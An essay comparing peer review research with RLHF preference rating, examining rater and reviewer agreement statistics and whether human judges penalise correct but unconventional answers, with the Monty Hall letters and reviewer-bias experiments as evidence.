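# What peer review research predicts about human feedback on unconventional correct answers

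## What do peer reviewers and preference raters have in common?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they pick. In peer review, an older practice, scientists judge one another's papers before publication and one another's proposals before funding. In both practices, people with little time judge work that may go beyond what they know, and they can mark down something correct because it looks unfamiliar.

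Researchers have studied peer review for decades, sometimes with randomized trials inside working journals and funding agencies. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) counts 52 published studies that intervened in a live review system. Preference raters, who compare AI answers for training, are much harder to study from outside. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls collecting their judgements one of the most opaque parts of the training process, and knows of no open model whose makers released both the full human data and the methods used to collect them. Peer review research can therefore help predict how raters behave where direct evidence is thin, provided the two jobs are alike in the relevant ways.

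### How peer review works

When a scientist submits a paper to a journal, an editor decides whether to send it to a few specialists for review. The specialists write reports recommending acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then makes a decision, and the scientist often gets a chance to reply and revise. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) reports that an evaluation usually takes several months, and that a full cycle of rejection and revision can take years. Grant reviewers have less information to judge, because they score proposals for research that nobody has done yet. The agency funds the proposals that score best.

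Boudreau points out that reviewers do not normally repeat the experiment. They judge whether the methods look sound, the argument holds together and the result fits what the field already believes. A paper's importance becomes clear only later, and often its correctness does too, so a review is a forecast. Some forecasts fail badly. Aczel and colleagues mention journals and funders in economics, medicine and bioscience that turned down work which later became a citation classic or led to a Nobel Prize. Such cases prove that reviewers can reject excellent work, but they are little help in estimating how often it happens, since nobody compiles lists of the mediocre papers that reviewers rightly turned away.

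### How preference rating works

Lambert describes a three-stage recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. Developers start with a model that can only continue a text and train it on example questions with good answers until it can answer questions. Next they collect people's comparisons of answers and train a second model on them. Finally they use the second model to train the first one further.

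During the comparison stage, a rater sees a conversation and two possible replies, A and B, and rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie. For training, developers usually keep only which reply the rater preferred. This record, "A is better than B", is called a preference label. It leaves out the rater's reasons, and Lambert stresses that the preferred reply need not be correct. Both replies may be wrong, in which case the rater chose the one that seemed less wrong, clearer, or safer.

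The second model is the reward model. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. Developers usually fit it with a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, which assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. If the scores of the two answers are rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

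Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 raters should choose A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Fitting to a choice of B moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Once the fit is good enough, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

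The formula fits the scores to the raters' choices, whether or not those choices are correct. If most raters prefer a wrong answer, a perfectly fitted reward model will score it higher than the right one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) treats this as a limit of the method itself, because the training target is human approval, which can differ from what is good.

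### The Monty Hall letters

In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle in the American magazine *Parade*. It is known as the Monty Hall problem, after the host of a real game show. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors. Behind one is a car, and behind the others are goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, then offers the contestant a switch to the other closed door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, because switching wins two times in three.

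Her answer is right if the host always reveals a goat and always offers the switch. The contestant's first pick is wrong two times in three. Whenever it is wrong, the host has only one goat left to show, and the car must be behind the remaining door.

About 10,000 readers wrote to the magazine, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, and most told vos Savant that she was wrong. They thought the prize was equally likely to be behind either of the two closed doors. By her account, almost all the letter writers had understood the rules, so loose wording in the puzzle does not explain their letters. The mathematician Paul Erdős remained unconvinced until he saw a computer simulation.

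People who write to a columnist are self-selected, so the letters don't show what share of readers got it wrong. Better evidence comes from an experiment Granberg and Brown published in 1995, in which only 13% of 228 people chose to switch. If preference raters compared "switch" with "it makes no difference" and split in the same proportion, a reward model fitted to their labels with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the wrong answer about 1.9 points above the right one. Adding more raters of the same kind would not close the gap, because averaging does not remove an error that most judges share.

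Vos Savant's reply is an unconventional correct answer, meaning one that is right but differs from what its judge expects. Her reply differed in its conclusion, since readers expected one half and she answered two thirds.

An answer can also reach an expected conclusion by an unusual method. To support her claim, vos Savant asked readers to imagine a million doors, with the host opening all but one of the doors the contestant did not pick. A textbook solution would use conditional probabilities instead. Four professors writing in *The American Statistician* accepted her advice but rejected her argument for it. An answer may also draw on another field. Pigeons that face the choice repeatedly soon learn to switch every time, and a reply that argued from this finding would puzzle a judge who expected mathematics. Sometimes only the presentation is unfamiliar, such as a bare table of the three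 possible cases given to someone used to friendly paragraphs with headings.

These four forms deserve separate treatment because a judge can accept one and resist another. A rater who knows that two thirds is correct may still mark down the bare table, while a rater who is sure of one half will probably reject two thirds however well it is laid out. The novelty discount is the part of a lower score that comes from unfamiliarity rather than lower quality. Most replies that contradict an informed person's expectations are wrong, so a rater who is wary of them will be right more often than not, but will also mark down some that are correct.

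### What carries over from review to rating

Boudreau sorts everything that can affect a review into four components: the submission (Q), its author (A), the reviewer (R) and the review system (S). The evaluation of submission j by reviewer i is then

evaluation(i, j) = g(Qj, Aj, Ri, S) + εij

where g is some unknown function and ε is chance variation. The equation is bookkeeping and makes no claim about which influences are biases. It does transfer easily to preference rating.

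| Component | Peer review | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| Submission (Q) | Claims, methods and importance of a paper or proposal | Correctness, method and wording of an answer |
| Author (A) | Name, institution and past work, where reviewers can see them | An AI model, as a rule the same one for both answers |
| Reviewer (R) | A specialist in or near the field | A paid rater, or a user of the product |
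| System (S) | Choice of reviewers, score forms, the editor's or panel's decision | Instructions, pay, the A-or-B screen, the fitting of the reward model |

Peer reviewers and preference raters are most alike when they judge something new to them. Boudreau writes that "peer review evaluates new knowledge on the basis of existing knowledge", and raters do the same when an answer contains something they didn't already know. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which people who checked AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. That experiment measured missed errors rather than missed merits, but the same gap in knowledge can cause either mistake.

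How much is already known about a topic also affects whether judges make the same mistakes. According to Boudreau, reviewers in settled areas share training and conventions, and their judgements tend to agree, but near the edge of what is known, small differences in background lead them to disagree. If raters behave the same way, an answer that contradicts a settled belief should lose almost every comparison, as "switch" would have in 1990. An answer that is merely strange, on a matter where nobody has firm expectations, should get mixed verdicts, and extra raters would help there. Aczel and colleagues report that agreement among reviewers is low in practice.

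Neither group has much time. Aczel and colleagues write that reviewers with the right expertise often lack the time and the incentive to write a careful report. Raters who are paid per item earn more by hurrying.

Peer reviewers and preference raters both rely on cues when they lack time and knowledge. A reviewer who cannot verify a result may look at the author's reputation or university, which Boudreau considers a rational way to improve a forecast. Raters have no author to look up, so they take their cues from the text. Casper and colleagues note that raters approve of answers with a confident tone even when the answers are wrong. Lambert identifies length, formatting, the opening words of a reply and agreement with the reader's own opinions as other cues. These cues are useful to the extent that they accompany quality. An answer in an unfamiliar form may be good but lack them, which leaves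 a hurried rater little reason to look further.

### What does not carry over

Journals and funders ask for novelty, so a reviewer who finds a paper strange at least knows that the editor hopes for something new, and the review form may ask for an originality score. People seldom ask an AI assistant for originality when they want it to explain a tax rule or repair a program, and the raters' instructions reflect that. Raters will therefore probably mark down an unconventional answer more than reviewers mark down an unconventional paper. But fewer answers will be marked down this way, because most everyday questions have a good conventional answer.

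Reviewers are specialists. For years many raters were not, but that is changing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes corporate professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Generalists should rely more than specialists on cues and common belief, so the predicted error is worse for answers that need field knowledge. But specialists can have a stake in the outcome, and some reviewers obstruct papers that are unfavourable to their own research. Raters lack this motive because they have no rival theory to protect.

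Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgements. This practice has no close parallel in peer review. Selecting for agreement screens out careless applicants, but it may also screen out those who know that the expected answer is wrong, and so make shared errors more common.

Another difference should weaken the predictions. Nobody can know a proposal's quality at the time of review, but many AI answers are simply right or wrong, and a rater can sometimes find out which by running code or looking up a date. The discount should shrink when a check is easy and the rater bothers to make it. People can skip even easy checks, as when thousands wrote letters about vos Savant's answer instead of testing it with three playing cards. The predictions should therefore hold best for answers that a rater cannot check in the time allowed,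 or feels no need to check.

Knowing the correct answer also makes the prediction easier to test. Boudreau warns that a real paper combines novelty, rigour and importance, so nobody can vary one and hold the others constant. A novel paper that scores badly may just be a weaker paper. With AI answers, a researcher can rewrite one correct solution in a strange format and see whether its score drops. Researchers can also count raters' mistakes, whereas review studies mostly measure disagreement.

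Peer review and preference rating also differ in what happens after a rejection. Scientists whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal, where other reviewers may like it, and much of the work behind those Nobel Prizes was published in some such way. A model in training has no similar recourse, because the reward model applies the same learned preferences to every answer it produces, including answers on subjects that no rater ever saw. The consequences of a bias therefore spread much further, since training on a biased score can make the disfavoured kind of answer rarer, even though the discount in any single judgement is no larger. Competition between AI companies partly offsets this because each trains its own reward models, but the companies draw on some of the same labour. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese feature article on this workforce, reports that Mercor, which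 recruits professionals to produce training data, has had both OpenAI and Anthropic as customers.

Finally, a reviewer usually scores a submission on its own, while a rater compares two answers, so an unconventional answer loses only if the other one looks better. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the current version of the model they are training. Raters will then tend to compare an answer the model rarely gives with one it gives often, which is usually the conventional one. This should work against unusual answers. Authors can also write to the editor, and vos Savant had three more columns to explain herself, but a rater reads an answer once, with no reply from the model.

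### Where human labels still matter in 2026

Automatic checks have taken over much of the training on questions with definite answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this approach, usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, explains that a program tests the outcome by checking whether the mathematical answer matches or the code passes its tests. Developers can also build preference pairs without a rater by labelling a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

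A program that compares a final answer with a stored one is a large gain for unconventional correct answers. If the stored answer is "2/3", the program will reward vos Savant's conclusion whether the reply uses a million doors, pigeons or only a table. The remaining danger is that the stored answer may be wrong. If one of the 1990 letter-writers had supplied it, the program would have marked "2/3" wrong every time, whereas an occasional human rater might have accepted it.

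Much professional work has no such test. No program can establish that a financial analysis or advertising copy is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like, 科技迷M reports. One Mercor worker in the article invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal reply to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours. In training, an AI model can use such a list, called a rubric, to score other answers. People therefore state their expectations before anyone has seen the answer being scored. Whether an unexpected answer fares better this way depends on how the rubric is written.

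AI models have also taken over many of the plain A-or-B comparisons. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some research suggests sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. The Monty Hall results fit the human half of that rule poorly, because people strongly favoured one answer rather than guessing at random.

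The work left to human raters is thus weighted towards difficult cases, open-ended tasks, and tone and style. Lambert thinks preference training mostly affects style. Automatic checking therefore protects unfamiliar presentation the least of the four forms. A program can confirm that the answer is two thirds, but developers still rely on people's taste, or on models that imitate it, to decide how a good explanation should read.

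## How far do reviewers and raters agree?

A preference label records one person's choice. If another rater would have picked the other answer, the reward model learns partly about the answers and partly about the rater who compared them. Peer review has the same problem, and researchers have measured it since the 1960s by comparing different reviewers' judgments of the same manuscript. Studies of preference data now use some of the same measures, so agreement in the two fields can be roughly compared.

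### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

People agree partly by luck, so a raw percentage makes judges look better than they are. Take NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Two committees that drew lots at that rate would still agree on about 65% of papers, mostly because both would reject most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

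kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the 2021 conference in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. The committees reached the same verdict on 77.0% of them, against 64.9% expected by chance. That is 12.1 percentage points above chance out of a possible 35.1, so kappa is about a third.

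Kappa suits decisions such as accept or reject. For scores, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC). Scores vary because some papers are better than others, and also because reviewers of the same paper disagree. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the papers:

ICC = variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance between reviewers of the same paper)

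If the variance between papers is 1 and the variance between reviewers of the same paper is 3, the ICC is 1/4. In this simple model, that is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores. Kappa and the ICC both measure inter-rater reliability, which is how closely independent judges agree. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or higher are good.

### When two sets of reviewers judge the same work

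By that rule, single reviewers do poorly. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean ICC of 0.34 (counting squared correlations as ICCs) and a mean kappa of 0.17. These figures may be too high, because small studies reported more agreement than large ones, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies with poor agreement tend to stay unpublished. When they gave large studies more weight, the mean ICC fell to 0.23. The pooled studies showed no detectable difference between the natural and social sciences, although some researchers had suggested that reviewers in the natural sciences should agree more because they share more theory.

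Funding agencies face the same difficulty. In a 1981 paper, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon compared the original review scores of 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation with scores from a new set of reviewers. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, but using the new scores would have moved 25 to 30% of the proposals across the funding line.

Pier and colleagues (2018) staged a mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded, and estimated the reliability at zero. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain why this doesn't prove that peer review is arbitrary, as other writers have claimed. All 25 proposals were good enough to win funding, so they differed little in quality. When the variance between proposals shrinks and the variance between reviewers stays the same, the ICC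 falls towards zero, even if the reviewers are good judges of quality. Across 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues estimated an ICC of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three.

In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees each decided whether to accept the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, from 2014, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). In 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 (23.0%). In both years, the other committee would have rejected about half the papers that one committee accepted. A paper rejected by one committee in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

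Many of the papers that split the committees were borderline, and Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the 2021 disagreement rate drops to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite verdicts. Outside such an experiment, an author sees only one committee's reviews, and can't tell from a unanimous rejection that another committee might have unanimously liked the paper. Even co-authors, who know the work intimately, disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked their own joint papers.

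Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counts these two experiments as the only direct measurements of their kind. Huang fitted a statistical model to public scores from another machine learning conference, ICLR, and used it to simulate second committees for the years 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the model underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment. It predicted 21.9%, while the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

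### Better at rejecting than at ranking?

A second committee would change half of the accepted papers but still reject most of the rejected ones. Boudreau concludes from the wider experimental literature that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at making fine distinctions among the better ones. The 2021 data fit this. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how consistent the committees would have been if the conference had set a different acceptance threshold. In the table, "improvement on chance" is kappa written as a percentage.

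| Papers let in | Acceptance rate | Improvement on chance | Accepted papers the other committee would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks and highlights | 3.1% | 8% | 88.8% |
| Actual acceptances without the borderline ones | 16.0% | 25% | 63.2% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 35% | 50.6% |
| Actual acceptances plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 35% | 42.7% |

At the most selective end, one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and they had 3 in common.

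This pattern is partly statistical. When a cutoff is near the end of any noisy scale, few cases fall clearly beyond it, so kappa drops there even if reviewers judge good and bad papers equally well. Talks also went to papers with broad appeal, which is a matter of taste. Showing that reviewers are better at judging weak papers requires comparing their agreement at both ends of the scale.

Erosheva and colleagues sorted the NIH applications by average score and measured agreement within slices of different sizes. When they started from the best applications, the estimated reliability stayed at zero until the slice held about 70% of all applications. When they started from the worst, it began to rise at about 45%. Sorting applications by the same scores whose agreement is being measured pushes the estimate towards zero in any narrow slice. But that affects both ends, and the difference between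 them still suggests that reviewers are better at filtering out weak applications than at ranking strong ones.

Cortes and Lawrence used citations instead. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with citation counts seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. But citations are a crude measure of merit, and, as with Pier's 25 proposals, reviewers had already removed most of the variation among the accepted papers.

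Boudreau concedes that the experiments never observe a submission's true quality, so the evidence mainly shows that reviewers agree about what to reject. If every reviewer rejects a sound but unusual paper, their agreement still counts as successful screening.

The claim predicts that preference raters will agree well when one answer is plainly bad and poorly when both are decent. This matters more as models improve, because a good model will often produce two decent answers.

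### Agreement among preference raters

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked people to score pairs of AI replies to 100 prompts on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Some participants read the replies and others heard them in a synthetic voice. The ICC was 0.241 for a single reader and 0.312 for a single listener, a difference that could be due to chance.

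Broukhim and colleagues also had AI models score the replies, and the results supported the filter claim fairly well. When the AI scores for two replies differed widely, one human rating matched the whole human panel's preference on 76 to 78% of prompts. When the AI scores were close, it matched on 49 to 52%, about the rate expected by chance.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged every pair of replies. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises a large disagreement ("A is much better" against "B is much better") more than a small one. Agreement was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers also read a sample of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample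 and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and format in 20% and 32%. Errors in the replies, which some raters may have missed or considered unimportant, were a factor in 14% and 24%.

Most of these disputes were about how an answer should look or what the question meant. When neither reply contains an obvious error, a correct answer in an unfamiliar form can therefore lose the comparison because of a rater's taste in format. Standard reward models make this worse because, as Zhang and colleagues found, they favour one reply about as strongly when raters are split as when they agree.

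HelpSteer2's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs, with specialist raters for science, programming and foreign languages. That figure was calculated after filtering out disagreement, so it doesn't show how often raters agree. Each pair had three to five labels, of which the team kept the three that agreed best, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. HelpSteer2 scored 0.878 after similar filtering, against the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found with every label included. The rating scales differed too, so the filtering may not explain the whole gap.

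In the closest counterpart to grant review, AI safety researchers judged research proposals written by an AI model. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had four researchers score each proposal alone, then discuss it in pairs and revise their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, but it didn't rise over all judgements. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

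Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, and an AI model sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. More often the researchers had different expectations about what would work (23%) or weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently (21%). A second reading might correct the misreadings, but it probably wouldn't resolve the differences in expectations and priorities. The study had no research results to check the labels against, so the 77% measures researchers' agreement with their colleagues, not their accuracy.

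We can't conclude that journal reviewers are more reliable than text raters from figures of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.24 for one rater. An ICC depends on how varied the items are, as the NIH proposals showed, and nobody has matched the spread of quality in chatbot replies to the spread in manuscripts. Broukhim and colleagues' ICC also covers replies to 100 different prompts, so it rises if raters agree that some prompts got better replies than others. That agreement doesn't help in choosing between two replies to the same prompt. Weighted kappa, unlike plain kappa, gives credit for near misses. The TASTE percentages are not corrected for chance. Earlier studies of preference data also mostly reported raw percentages, such as 63% for one well-known set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If both options are equally likely to win, 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

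### What averaging can repair

Both fields deal with unreliable judges by using several. A formula named after the psychologists Spearman and Brown predicts how much this helps. If one judge has reliability R₁, the average of n judges has

Rₙ = n × R₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × R₁)

Averaging the scores of n judges divides the variance between judges by n, because one judge's harsh error tends to cancel another's generous one, but it doesn't change the variance between items. For a text rater with R₁ = 0.241, the formula predicts 0.49 with three raters and 0.74 with nine. Broukhim and colleagues measured 0.738 with an average of 8.9 raters, which is close to the prediction. Reaching 0.90 would take 29 raters.

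The formula can also estimate a single reviewer's reliability from the correlation between committees' average scores, which allows a fairer comparison with peer review. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before any discussion. Huang finds that papers that year usually had four reviewers, which implies a reliability of about 0.25 for a single reviewer. The 2014 committees' scores correlated at 0.55, with about three reviewers per paper on each committee, which implies 0.29. The items and scales still differ, but on these figures a single conference reviewer is about as reliable as a single text rater.

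The 2014 data also suggest that agreement within one group of reviewers may overstate how far independent reviewers would agree. From all the conference's reviews, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variation in a reviewer's score, once corrected for general harshness or leniency, was common to all reviewers of the paper. They thought this matched the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. The correlation was probably lower because reviewers of the same paper read one another's reports and adjust, so they agree more than they would if they worked independently. Preference raters usually work alone, so their agreement is easier to interpret in this respect.

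### Random noise and shared error

The Spearman-Brown formula treats whatever judges have in common as the truth. Suppose a judge's score is really made of three parts:

score = quality + shared error + private error

Private error is random noise that differs from judge to judge, such as a misreading, fatigue or a choice the same rater would reverse tomorrow, and averaging shrinks it. Shared error is the same for most judges, as when they all distrust an unfamiliar method. It remains after averaging, and the ICC counts it as agreement. A novelty discount that every rater applied equally could therefore make a dataset look more reliable. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers by the number of references. The committees' decisions would be perfectly consistent and mostly wrong. Cortes and Lawrence add that if errors are unavoidable, some variation may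 even be welcome, because it stops reviewers from rejecting the same type of paper every time.

Real groups of raters usually contain both kinds of error. Consider a correct but unconventional answer paired with a familiar wrong one. Suppose 20% of raters can check the answer, and they choose the correct one 95% of the time. The other 80% can't check it and go by how it looks, choosing it 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a mixture like this is plausible for a technical question put to a general workforce. The correct answer's share of the labels is

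0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43

A reward model fitted to many such labels with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the correct answer only about 0.28 points below the wrong one. With a gap that small, 43% may seem close enough to a majority that more raters would correct the result.

Developers commonly reduce several labels on a pair to a majority vote, but here adding raters makes the correct answer less likely to win. It wins 43% of the time with one randomly drawn rater, 40% with three, 33% with nine, and only about 8% with 101. The larger the group, the more closely its vote follows the leaning of the whole workforce, which is against the correct answer. Extra raters help only when more than about 31% of raters can check the answer, because the correct answer then gets over half the labels.

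Agreement statistics would not reveal the problem. Two raters drawn at random from this workforce agree on the pair 51% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if the two answers were equally good, so someone looking only at the labels would probably conclude that they were. High agreement doesn't show that raters are right, either. In Granberg and Brown's Monty Hall experiment, where 13% of people switched, two participants drawn at random would make the same choice 77% of the time, and usually the wrong one. Telling noise from shared error requires questions with known answers, or at least some knowledge of which raters were able to check.

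Filtering the data for agreement can remove that knowledge. Suppose five raters judge this pair, one of whom can check it. In about 65% of such groups, at least three of the other four choose the wrong answer. In those groups, if the labels are equally strong, a rule that keeps the three labels in closest agreement would keep three wrong ones. If the rater who checked chose correctly, the rule would discard that label as an outlier.

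## Do reviewers mark down novel work?

Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether most reviewers distrust unfamiliar work. They can test for this bias by sending reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in the unfamiliar part. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, that part caused the difference.

### Two versions of one paper

Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000), in *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*, wrote two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except that one described an orthodox treatment and the other an unorthodox one. They sent each of 398 reviewers a randomly chosen version. The odds of a favourable rating were 3.01 times as high for the orthodox version.

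Odds are favourable ratings divided by unfavourable ones. If half the reviewers had liked the orthodox version, an odds ratio of 3.01 would mean that about 25% liked the unorthodox one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 8.25, so in the same example the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 49%, and 49% is hardly different from half. Only 141 forms were usable. Reviewers who found the unorthodox treatment absurd may have been more or less likely than others to respond, which would distort the comparison. The experiment is fair evidence of a penalty, but the size of that penalty remains very uncertain.

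Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested reviewers who were committed to a theory. Psychologists were arguing about whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it. Behaviourists, who used rewards to change behaviour, denied this almost unanimously. Mahoney invented a study in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, and sent it to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal, 67 of whom replied. In one version, the rewarded children stayed more interested in the puzzles after the toys stopped. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves, so that the rewards seemed to have reduced the children's interest. A third group of reviewers saw no results, and two more groups saw ambiguous ones. The introduction, methods and bibliography were the same in every version. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

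| What the reviewers read | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supporting their theory | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Results contradicting their theory | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Ambiguous results (two groups) | 2.5 and 2.7 | 1.6 and 1.7 | 0.5 and 1.4 |

Reviewers who saw results that supported their views recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw no results. Reviewers therefore seem to penalize unwelcome results but give little or no bonus for welcome ones. They also rated the same methods lower when they disliked the results.

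The most telling result came from a mistake Mahoney had overlooked in the manuscript, which described dividing eight children into groups of three. Of the 12 reviewers who read welcome results, 3 (25%) noticed the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 (71.4%) who read unwelcome results. Groups this small make every average in the table imprecise. The methods ratings differed significantly in the planned comparison of welcome with unwelcome results, but not across all five groups.

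EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest for science editors, summarises a similar test that Emerson, Warme and colleagues later ran with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The two versions of a clinical trial differed only in whether the main finding was positive or "no difference". Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, rated its methods higher, and found more errors in the "no difference" version. A finding of no difference is disappointing rather than unorthodox, so this trial does not measure a penalty for novelty. It does confirm, with three times as many reviewers, that a conclusion can change people's opinion of the methods behind it.

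### When doubt is reasonable

A reviewer could defend the lower score for the unorthodox treatment. Suppose a trial reports a benefit 80% of the time when a treatment works, and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If an orthodox treatment had a 50% chance of working before the trial, a positive report raises that chance to

0.50 × 0.80 / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.94

If an unorthodox treatment had only a 5% chance to begin with, the same report raises it to

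0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.46

These starting chances are invented, but they illustrate how two equally good reports can leave one claim nearly certain and the other more likely false than true. A journal that wants to publish true claims has reason to prefer the nearly certain one. This applies to finished studies too because, as Boudreau notes, completing a study does not prove its result valid.

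The argument justifies doubting the conclusion, but it less easily justifies the lower marks for methods. A surprising result may be a sign of a hidden fault, just as a bathroom scale that shows 20 kilos for an adult is probably broken. That would be a good reason to check the surprising paper more closely, and Mahoney's reviewers did find a real error that way. But the paper with welcome results contained the same error, and most reviewers missed it. Someone who checks only the surprising paper will find more faults there even when both papers have the same ones.

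Reasonable doubt and prejudice both lead preference raters to vote for the familiar answer, so the labels look the same, but the two causes need different remedies. Good evidence should change a doubtful rater's mind, while a prejudiced rater will look for faults in it.

### A grant competition with random assignment

Researchers can control every word of an invented paper, but real work varies in how novel it is. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied novelty in a real competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long. It recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers from its faculty, only some of whom had published on these diseases. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to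 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who the other evaluators were.

The study needed a number for how far each evaluator's expertise lay from each proposal, which is called intellectual distance. A librarian described every proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers, about 12 terms each. The evaluators' published papers already carried such terms. Boudreau and colleagues turned both into lists of numbers with one position per term. The proposal's list, p, has a 1 for each term that applies and a 0 elsewhere. The evaluator's list, e, has the number of that person's papers with the term. The overlap between them is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

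overlap = (p · e) / (|p| × |e|)

Here p · e is the sum of the products of matching positions in the two lists, and |p| is the square root of the sum of the squares in p. For example, a proposal might cover diabetes and insulin, and an evaluator might have three papers on diabetes and four on kidneys. With the terms in the order diabetes, insulin, kidneys, p is (1, 1, 0) and e is (3, 0, 4). The overlap is 3 / (1.41 × 5), or about 0.42. An evaluator who shared no terms with the proposal would score 0. The researchers then ranked all the pairs from closest to most distant.

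Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by looking at every pair of its terms, so a proposal with 12 terms had 66 pairs. They counted what share of these pairs had never occurred together in the roughly 21 million papers indexed by PubMed, the main database of medical research, and ranked the proposals by that share. Because this measure doesn't depend on the evaluator, a highly novel proposal could still lie close to a particular evaluator's field.

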